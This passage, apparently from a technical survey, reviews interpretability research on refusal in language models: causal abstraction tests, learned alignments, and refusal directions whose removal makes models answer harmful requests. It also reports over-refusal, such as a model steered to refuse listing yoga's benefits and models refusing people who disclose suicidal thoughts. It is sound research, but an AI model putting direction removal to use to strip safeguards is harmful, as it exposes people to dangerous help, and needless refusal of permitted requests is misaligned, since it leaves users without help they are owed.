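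In a toy network, a researcher can check every case. Geiger and colleagues use a task called hierarchical equality, in which the network takes two pairs of shapes as input and classifies whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one matching. The high-level model has one intermediate variable for each pair. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each variable. A network whose weights they set by hand agrees with the high-level model in every case. A language model has too many possible prompts to test them all, so researchers test a sample and report how often it agrees with the high-level model.

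### Reading interchange intervention accuracy

That share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

$$\text{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathsf{Proj}_{\text{Out}}(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathsf{Proj}_{\text{Out}}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big]\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the distribution from which the researcher draws interventions. If the base and source are always the same prompt, IIA is ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a lower IIA, which means it computes the right answers differently from the high-level model.

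An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the swaps should have changed the output. Suppose the high-level model predicts a changed output for only 20 of 100 prompt pairs. If the network follows the high-level model on ordinary prompts, an intervention that does nothing will match the other 80 predictions and score 0.80. A score of 0.85 could then mean that the swap produced only 5 of the 20 expected changes.

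The refusal rule has the same problem. There are four kinds of prompt (harmful or harmless, defensive or not), which makes 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping Defensive should change the reply only when the base is harmful and the two prompts differ in Defensive, which is true of 4 combinations. If all 16 are equally common, three interventions score as follows:

| Intervention | Correct where the reply should change | Correct where it should stay the same | IIA |
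|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Make the reply follow the source prompt | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Swap only Defensive | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows the effect of a patch that copies the final residual stream at the last position. This patch isolates nothing, yet it produces three of the four expected changes. Its IIA is the same as with no intervention, and only the separate counts show that the two fail in opposite ways.

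### Learning the alignment

A poor choice of alignment can make a correct hypothesis fail. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a two-neuron network that computes AND, and relabelling its inputs turns it into the refusal rule. Let $a$ be 1 when a request is harmful, and let $c$ be 1 when it is not defensive. The two neurons are

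$$n_1 = a\cos 20^\circ - c\sin 20^\circ, \qquad n_2 = a\sin 20^\circ + c\cos 20^\circ$$

and the network refuses when $n_1 + n_2 > 1.8$. The sum is 1.88 when $a$ and $c$ are both 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network follows the rule on every prompt.

Aligning Harmful with $n_1$ fails the test because each neuron mixes the two variables. The base is the bread prompt ($a = 0$, $c = 1$), where the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. The source is the request to get into a stranger's account ($a = 1$, $c = 1$), where they are 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base's $n_1$ with the source's should produce a refusal, but the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers. Rotating the pair of neurons back by 20° recovers $a$ and $c$ as separate coordinates, and swapping the coordinate for $a$ gives the predicted refusal.

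Swapping neurons assumes, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) puts it, that a high-level variable is localised in a particular set of them. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, drops this assumption and learns the rotation. It works like this:

1. Choose a layer and token position, and decide how many dimensions each high-level variable gets.
2. Run the network on a base and a source prompt, and rotate both activations, $h_b$ and $h_s$, with an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the axes without stretching anything.
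3. Overwrite the chosen coordinates of the base activation with those of the source, then rotate back. If $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is
$$h' = R^\top\big(Rh_b + P(Rh_s - Rh_b)\big)$$
4. Run the remaining layers from $h'$ and compare the output with the high-level model's prediction.
5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more probable, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat over many pairs.
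6. Fix $R$ and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write out the training objective. In simplified notation it is

$$\text{loss}(R) = -\sum_n \log p_R(y_n \mid b_n, s_n)$$

where $y_n$ is the output that the high-level model predicts for base $b_n$ and source $s_n$, and $p_R$ is the probability the network gives it after the swap. Unlike a probe, DAS learns which part of the activation has the right effect on the output.

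When a variable gets only one dimension, step 3 reduces to

$$h' = h_b + (\hat{r}^\top h_s - \hat{r}^\top h_b)\,\hat{r}$$

which changes the size of the activation along one direction $\hat{r}$ and nothing else. DAS could therefore search for a refusal direction. The objective needs an output it can score, though. For refusal, the obvious choice is a refusing first token, which brings back the weaknesses of first-token scores.

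Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on both a small network trained on hierarchical equality and a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. For the language model's task, the high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second.

But the subspace they found for entailment contained two smaller ones, each representing the identity of one word, from which later layers could compute entailment. The subspaces for equality couldn't be split this way. A subspace that passes every test for the Harmful variable could likewise represent the requested action and its target, with later layers computing whether the combination is harmful. A perfect score on a single variable can't rule this out without an attempt to split the subspace.

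*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied a faster version, Boundless DAS, to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. Boundless DAS learns some choices that earlier versions made by trying every option. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and a high-level model with two true-or-false variables described how it did so. The alignment still held when the inputs and instructions changed.

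### When every algorithm fits

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A network might store a variable in a curved or tangled form that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the rotation gives way to any invertible function, and proved that the test then becomes empty. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
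- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations, so the activation still identifies the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the order in which the algorithm computes its variables.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

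Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some invertible function, as long as real inputs produce the swapped-in values.

The second and third assumptions suggest why. If an activation identifies the prompt, a complicated enough function can compute any property of the prompt from it and put that property in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse function only needs to return some activation that leads to the predicted output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The function then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. In the refusal example, the rule with two variables and the rule with Risky alone would both score 1.00, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

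The second assumption seems mild for transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third assumption can fail in theory, because the final layer may be too narrow to make every token the most probable one, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

The theorem proves that a suitable alignment function exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited set of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple, and a high-level model with one variable for the order of the names. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the alignment function was a reversible neural network.

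IIA was near-perfect on models of every size with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because a random network doesn't solve the task. The result is arguably more damaging than the theorem, since the high-level model describes an ability the network doesn't have. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an alignment function with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage of training.

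A powerful function can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where the equality variables were easiest to manipulate. The drop disappeared with the non-linear function. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but allowing any function makes the test almost impossible to fail.

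### Restricting the map, or asking more of it

Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Their results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. They admit that they can't turn this into a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task. A linear swap can also mislead by acting through a dormant pathway that natural inputs never use.

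Requiring linearity also rules out some structures that exist. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its place in the sequence in the vector's length, and a rotation can't separate the two. For this reason, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the journal version of Geiger and colleagues' theory, does not build linearity into its definitions. It allows any invertible change of variables whose results can be altered independently (which it calls an intervention algebra), and treats which changes are useful as an empirical question.

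Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer the theorem differently. They compare it to Hilary Putnam's and John Searle's arguments that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. They are willing to accept the loose definition. Any alignment that passes every swap, however contorted, gives a researcher control over the network in the high-level model's terms. But they deny that every such alignment explains the network's behaviour.

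On their account, part of a network represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information in the task, and the part can get the property wrong. The last condition provides another test of the refusal rule. Some users will falsely claim a protective purpose, and the model will sometimes answer them. If the network computes Defensive, the aligned activation should take its "true" value on those prompts, even though the correct label is false. A researcher could check this without further training.

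Geiger, Harding and Icard also want an explanation to predict what a model does on inputs unlike those used to find the alignment. They cite a 2025 paper as evidence that this is possible. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* used linear maps to find causal variables, then predicted how models would do on altered versions of a task. In the price task, for example, the altered question might give the price in Turkish lira.

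Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps failed a test of this kind. IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The same maps did well on new sentences with names from the training set, so holding out a random share of the data isn't enough. An alignment for Harmful trained on questions about fraud should also work on questions about weapons or poisons.

We can't rely on the difficulty of training to keep out false alignments. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that the contorted maps proved very hard to find, even with multi-layered reversible networks. In the equality experiments, this was true for only one algorithm, which copies the first input before doing anything else and stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear maps for the other algorithms were easy enough to learn.

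### How far this has reached refusal

Full abstraction tests of refusal are rare. Most causal work on refusal removes or inserts one signal and measures how much the refusal score changes, without a high-level model to predict the result of each combination of values. *From Detection to Refusal* came closer by testing a link in a chain from detecting harm to refusing, but it measured how much the refusal heads' output changed rather than checking predicted replies across many combinations.

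The closest work to DAS on refusal is Kim's *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), which used interchange interventions to learn an invertible non-linear map. Kim paired harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, and swapped a single coordinate of the mapped activation at one position. Because Kim regards refusal as having no fixed signature in the output tokens, the training objective rewarded swaps that made later activations resemble those on harmless prompts.

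In the final test, Kim set the coordinate to its average over harmless prompts and scored replies to 313 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, a judge whose scores run from 0 to 1 and rise when a reply gives real help. As a check, Kim trained a linear map in the same way:

| Map | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, one coordinate | 0.813 | 0.760 |
| Linear, one coordinate | 0.010 | 0.072 |

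The non-linear coordinate therefore has a large causal effect on refusal in both models. Kim concludes that a non-linear feature governs refusal and is located mainly in the middle layers. That would be notable, because Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

The evidence for non-linearity is weaker than the table suggests. Both maps were limited to one coordinate, so the comparison can't distinguish a curved feature from a linear one that occupies several dimensions. Linear methods that intervene at many positions also scored comparably to the non-linear map. The non-linear intervention is far smaller in total (3.5 for Llama, against 1,816 for adding a fixed direction), and Kim argues that this makes it more precise. Almost all of that difference arises because the fixed direction was added at an average of 572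 places, with a size of about 3.2 at each.

Sutter and colleagues' results also raise the worry that the map itself may produce the effect. Kim's best evidence against this is a sweep over layers, in which the same training mostly failed in early layers, worked best in the middle and worked less well in later layers. A map able to impose any behaviour should have worked in every layer. But the early failures have another possible explanation. Changing one position in an early layer leaves the harmful words intact at the other positions, where later attention heads can still read them. Kim doesn't report training the same kind of map on a made-up distinction between prompts, which would show how much of the effect the map can produce on its own.

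Even if the feature is real, the experiment tests a high-level model with only one variable. Every training pair calls for the same change, from refusing to answering the prompt, so a map that pushed every prompt towards an answer would pass the test. Testing the rule that uses both Harmful and Defensive would require prompts of all four kinds, a separate alignment for each variable, and many swaps that should leave the reply unchanged.

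## Directions for refusing and for judging harm

In the best-known causal test of refusal, Arditi and colleagues searched 13 open chat models for a direction in the residual stream that controls whether the model refuses. The models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 series. Developers have since replaced these models, but most later work on refusal directions starts from the same method.

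### Finding the refusal direction

The method starts with 128 harmful prompts and 128 harmless ones. The experimenters look at the token positions between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply, which hold only template markers. For each layer $l$ and each of these positions $i$, they average the residual stream over each set of prompts and subtract:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

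Here $\mu$ is the average on harmful prompts and $\nu$ is the average on harmless ones. The length of $r$ is the distance between the two averages, and $\hat{r}$ is the unit vector in the direction of $r$.

This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues choose among them by intervening on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They score each intervention with their first-token measure, the log-odds that the reply opens with a refusing token. A candidate has to meet three conditions:

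- Adding it to the harmless prompts makes the average score positive, so that a refusal becomes more likely than not.
- Removing it barely changes the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts.
- It doesn't come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only encode the word that opens a refusal, such as "I".

Among the candidates that pass, they keep the one whose removal most lowers the refusal score on harmful prompts. The averages therefore only supply candidates, and the final choice depends on causal effects. A direction that perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts but had no influence on refusal would be rejected.

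### Removing the direction and adding it

Removal tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

The subtraction sets the activation's size along the direction to zero and leaves the rest alone. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and position, because otherwise a later layer could write the signal back. Addition tests whether the direction is sufficient:

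$$x' = x + r$$

They add $r$ at every position, but only at the layer it came from.

Removing the direction $r$ is not the reverse of adding it. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with an average of (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then $r$, the difference between the averages, is (2, 0), and adding it to the harmless average gives the harmful average. Removing the direction from the harmful average sets the first coordinate to zero, which gives (0, 1), a value typical of neither group.

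For the final tests, Arditi and colleagues used 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. The unaltered models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe replies, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

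In the selection stage, the strength of the effect varied across models. Removing the direction lowered the average log-odds of a refusing first token to between −4.2 and −14.4, and even −4.2 corresponds to a probability of only about 1.4%. Adding it on harmless prompts raised the log-odds to between 0.13 and 7.7. The lowest value, for Llama 3 70B, corresponds to a probability of about 53%, so the first-token results for that model are weak evidence that the direction is enough to cause refusal.

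Removing the direction would reveal little about refusal if it damaged the whole model. In the largest model of each series, removing it changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the test's questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

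### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

Arditi and colleagues claim that, in each of the 13 models, removing a certain direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They call this an existence proof. They don't claim to have found the best such direction, and they don't settle what it represents. It might represent harm or danger, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in leading to refusals.

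The tests also don't show that the direction is unique. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, both 1 on a harmful prompt and both 0 on a harmless one, and the model refuses when their sum is above 1.5. Removing the direction (1, 0) on the harmful prompt leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Adding two units of it on the harmless prompt gives a sum of 2, so the model refuses. The direction (0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 0), also passes both tests, as does every direction between them.

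### Cones of refusal directions

Real models also have many directions that pass such tests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for them with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They then look for whole cones of directions. A cone contains every combination

$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

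of $k$ basis vectors $b_i$ that are at right angles to each other. Ruling out negative weights ensures that every direction in the cone points towards refusal.

To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often models complied with harmful requests after removing each one. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series. According to the project page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, higher-dimensional cones work better in larger Qwen 2.5 models.

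Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but finding a cone doesn't establish this. In the toy model, all the directions between (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a two-dimensional cone that passes both tests, yet the model uses only one quantity, the sum. Wollschläger and colleagues also show that two directions at right angles needn't be independent under intervention. They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, which also accounts for non-linear effects, and report refusal directions that meet it. Those directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms than the dimension of a cone is.

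### Different refusals, one shared effect

Joad and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same direction when it refuses for different reasons. They built 11 directions, each from prompts that call for a particular kind of refusal, such as refusing to help with crime, to perform a task beyond the model's abilities or to answer an incomplete question. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but several pairs were close to 0 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). The directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for missing abilities or missing information.

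Adding the directions had much the same effect despite these differences. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. As they added more of a direction, the model refused more of both the harmful and the benign prompts, and most directions pushed both refusal rates close to 100%. The researchers describe this as a single control knob for refusal.

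The similar final refusal rates are weak evidence that the directions act through a shared control, because any strong enough push towards refusal brings the rate near 100%. The rates at intermediate strengths are more informative, and Joad and colleagues report that the directions show a similar trade-off there between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, since adding it to Qwen 7B left these two rates almost unchanged, at 50% and 47%.

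The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. The direction built from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, and the one built from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Directions built from safety prompts led to refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

Removing the directions showed larger differences in refusal rates. Joad and colleagues took prompts of all kinds that a model had refused and measured the share it no longer refused:

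| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from one kind of prompt (range over 11) | 0.9% to 73.5% | 14.1% to 39.1% | 0.0% to 14.1% |
| Built from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A single direction can account for most refusals if it is built from sufficiently varied prompts. Joad and colleagues infer that the different kinds of refusal share a large component, which they attribute to a core of shared learned features.

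The low figures for directions built from a single kind of prompt limit how far the 2024 result extends. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues took their directions from the same layer and token position as Arditi and colleagues, yet removing the direction built from general safety prompts ended only 14.1% of refusals. Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety direction makes safety refusals collapse and leaves many others in place. That is hard to reconcile with such low figures, unless safety prompts made up only a small part of the test.

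### Replacing a component instead of removing it

Removal can leave an activation at a value that neither harmful nor harmless prompts produce. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared removal with a replacement taken from benign prompts. The method sorts activations into regions, each built around a real activation, and calls a region harmful if all its members come from harmful prompts. The average activations of the harmful regions define a span, which is the set of all their combinations. If $P$ projects an activation onto this span and $\bar{b}$ is the average of the benign regions, the swap is

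$$h' = h - Ph + P\bar{b}$$

Rumbelow ran the swap on 32 harmful prompts that had played no part in computing the averages, and a language-model judge decided whether each reply gave the harmful content requested. The table gives the share that did when the intervention was at layer 14:

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swap harmful component for benign | 0.88 | 0.91 |
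| Remove harmful component only | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Remove a benign-region span of equal dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remove an equal number of random directions | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In Gemma, removing the harmful component had no effect unless a benign value replaced it. An experimenter who tried only removal would have concluded that this span was irrelevant to refusal. Arditi and colleagues got strong effects from removal in other Gemma models, but they removed their direction at every layer, whereas Rumbelow intervened at one.

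The random controls are a limited test of the swap because they only remove components. Deleting arbitrary directions didn't produce harmful replies, but in Gemma neither did deleting the harmful component. A closer control would insert the benign average along random directions. The experiment also doesn't show how many dimensions of the span matter, so it doesn't establish whether refusal needs more than one.

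Rumbelow also found that the layers that most clearly separate harmful from benign prompts weren't the best places to intervene. At those layers, the swap produced harmful replies to only 22% of prompts in Gemma and 16% in Llama.

### Refusal in reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or answering with its first token, but a reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, so its decision can form later. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they had the model write five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. They scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, the judge Kim used.

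In all four models, scores varied less among replies from the same chain of thought than among replies from different chains, so the prompt alone did not determine the outcome. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation averaged 0.003 once the chain was fixed, so the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused.

Averaging the standard deviations within chains can itself produce part of such a drop. If one reply in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, but the average of the standard deviations within the five chains, with five replies each, is 0.08, whichever chain the reply came from. This effect can't explain the prompts whose scores had a standard deviation near 0.5 overall and near 0 within each chain. On those prompts, some chains led to refusals every time and others led to answers every time.

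Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked at where in the chain the outcome became fixed. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model rewrite the rest ten times from each point. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome. On one request, an opening that described someone else asking the question led to a score of 0.00 over 15 continuations, while a similar opening that presented the question as a problem to work out led to 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

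Besides these interventions on text, Yamaguchi and colleagues tested refusal directions, which they built by contrasting prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. They averaged activations over either the last tokens of the prompt or the whole chain of thought. Removing the direction increased harmful compliance in all four models, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

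That loss of reasoning ability makes the necessity test harder to interpret. A model that reasons less well may fail at both safety reasoning and mathematics, so a rise in compliance could partly reflect this damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a single direction separates refusal from other abilities less cleanly in reasoning models. They also counted unfinished outputs as zeros, so the scores may understate how often removing the direction stopped the model from refusing.

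### Telling the judgement of harm from the refusal

A direction built from harmful and harmless prompts could represent the judgement that a request is harmful, the refusal that usually follows, or both. To distinguish the two, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful one. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model refused.

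The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary refusal test can't be used to distinguish them. The harmfulness direction might be another refusal direction, like those in a cone.

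Zhao and colleagues separated them with what they call the reply inversion task. It uses the words "No" and "Certainly", which normally open a refusal and an acceptance, and reverses the situations that call for them:

1. Take a request, such as one to make a cake, and ask the model whether it could cause harm. Tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
2. Record the answer without any intervention. The correct answer is "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb, so the harmful request now calls for the accepting word.
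3. Add the harmfulness direction on the cake request. If the direction changes the model's judgement of harm, the answer should become "Certainly". If it only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No".
4. Add the refusal direction on the cake request and compare the answer with the same two predictions.
5. Repeat on the bomb request, subtracting the harmfulness direction in one run and adding the refusal direction in another.

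Zhao and colleagues report the answers in the last column:

| Request | Intervention | Prediction if the direction carries the judgement of harm | Prediction if it carries refusal | Reported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Cake | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
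| Bomb | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |

The harmfulness direction matches the judgement of harm on both requests, and the refusal direction matches refusal. The bomb request is needed to test the refusal direction because adding the direction has to change the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The correct answer for the cake request is already "No", so if it stays "No", the direction might have had no effect on this task.

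A "No" in this task isn't really a refusal, though, because it answers the question. A reader raised this in the comments on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a blog version of the paper. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by promoting words that express refusal. They said that if the prompt didn't ask for "No" or "Certainly", a model steered along this direction might decline to answer or might still say something like "No". The task is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement of harm, but it doesn't show whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

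Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differed more across risk categories than refusal directions did. Joad and colleagues found varied refusal directions, but the two findings are compatible because many of those directions came from refusals unrelated to harm.

If the two signals are separate, a model may answer a request that its activations mark as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this with some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The refusal signal was weak, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Rumbelow found something similar with plain harmful prompts that the models answered. In Llama, 75 of the 78 prompts still fell in harmful regions, as did 32 of the 34 in Gemma. Neither result comes from an intervention, so both show only that the information about harm is present. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to couple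 the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### Detecting a behaviour without controlling it

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a signal that is present but doesn't control the reply. It studies questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", rather than harmful requests. The right response is to say that there is no such place, but Gemma 2 2B made up an answer about 70% of the time.

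Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations on questions about invented things and on questions about real ones, the same method used to find a refusal direction. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) But adding the direction made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

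For output format, the same direction could be used both to detect and to change the model's behavior. The model normally wrapped JSON, a structured data format, in markers used for displaying code. The direction, taken from the model's output weights, could be used to detect whether the model would add these markers, and adding the direction removed them from every reply. None of 100 random directions of the same size had this effect.

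Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it doesn't predict whether the behaviour can be steered. For invented things, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 or −0.06, depending on how they built the detector. For output format, the detector they built from activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that controlled the format.

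The title overstates the failure of control, because at least one detection direction did change the model's answers. This second direction, built from output weights for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. On a small set of 20 invented things, adding it raised refusals from 60% to 85%. It worked at least as well as the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it, which gave 80%.

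The same method may have worked for Arditi and colleagues because they tested every candidate direction by intervention before choosing one. The difference between the averages for two groups of prompts shows where the groups differ, but only some of those differences affect the reply.

### Refusing people who disclose suicidal thoughts

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the refusal direction also acts on messages that aren't harmful requests, using social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing to engage with such a post can itself be a safety failure, because the person needs a response that takes the disclosure seriously.

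Goel and colleagues built the refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They removed it in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the two models with accessible activations that most often refused disclosures about suicide or self-harm. On held-out harmful requests, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 95% to 12% in Phi and from 87% to 2% in Llama. When they instead removed random directions of matched size as a control, Phi refused 94% of the requests and Llama refused 89%.

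For each model, the test on disclosures used all the posts it had refused earlier and, where possible, an equal number that it had engaged with. On posts from the online forum Reddit, the results were:

| Direction removed | Phi: refused | Phi: risky reply | Llama: refused | Llama: risky reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 44.7% | 34.0% | 48.2% |
| Refusal direction | 18.6% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 71.9% |
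| Random direction | 31.4% | 47.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

"Refused" includes replies that only referred the person elsewhere or stayed generic. Phi's explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, so most of its remaining refusals were referrals or generic replies. A "risky reply" has at least one fault on a 29-item checklist, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. A judge model scored both measures.

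About half of the selected posts had originally led to a refusal, but only about a third did when Goel and colleagues reran the unaltered models. If they had compared the altered models with the original replies, they would have mistaken this drop for an effect of the intervention.

A direction built without any examples about suicide contributes to models' refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Goel and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models treat a disclosure as a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a reason for this caution, since a model can refuse a request that its activations represent as harmless.

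Removing refusal made risky replies more common in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and both models' replies mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often. Instructions written with clinicians worked much better than removing refusal. When the prompt included them along with labels describing the Reddit posts, Phi refused 1.7% of the posts and gave risky replies to 2.9%.

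The instructions also shrank Phi's activations along the refusal direction. To test whether this caused the fall in refusals, Goel and colleagues applied the reduction without the instructions, then cancelled it with the instructions in place. The reduction alone cut refusals from 35.3% to 15.2%. Cancelling it raised them from 1.7% to 10.5%, but risky replies stayed at 3.7%. Changes along the refusal direction therefore explained part of the instructions' effect on refusal and almost none of their effect on the quality of the replies.

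In Llama, applying the reduction along the refusal direction without the instructions also lowered refusals, but random shifts of the same size lowered them by a similar amount. Cancelling the reduction with the instructions in place didn't bring refusals back. Without the random controls, the first result would have looked like evidence that the instructions worked through the refusal direction in Llama too.

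## Attention heads, neurons and learned features in refusal

A refusal direction belongs to the residual stream as a whole, so adding or removing it doesn't show which parts of the network produce it. To find out, researchers run the same interventions on individual parts, and the kind of part they choose limits what they can find. For example, a search over neurons alone will miss the attention heads that carry information from the word "bomb" to the end of the prompt. A single learned feature may combine the output of many heads and neurons.

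### Ranking heads by whole replies

Most patching experiments score only the first token of a reply. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score the whole reply instead. Their method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), starts from 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one token, such as "Instructions to plant a flower" and "Instructions to plant a bomb". The model answers both, which gives a helpful reply $r_o$ to the harmless prompt $p_o$ and a refusal $r_c$ of the harmful one. For each head $Z$, the experimenters rerun the harmless prompt with the head's output set to its value $z_c$ from the harmful prompt, and compute

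$$\mathrm{IE}(Z) = \log \pi(r_c \mid p_o, Z \leftarrow z_c) - \log \pi(r_o \mid p_o, Z \leftarrow z_c)$$

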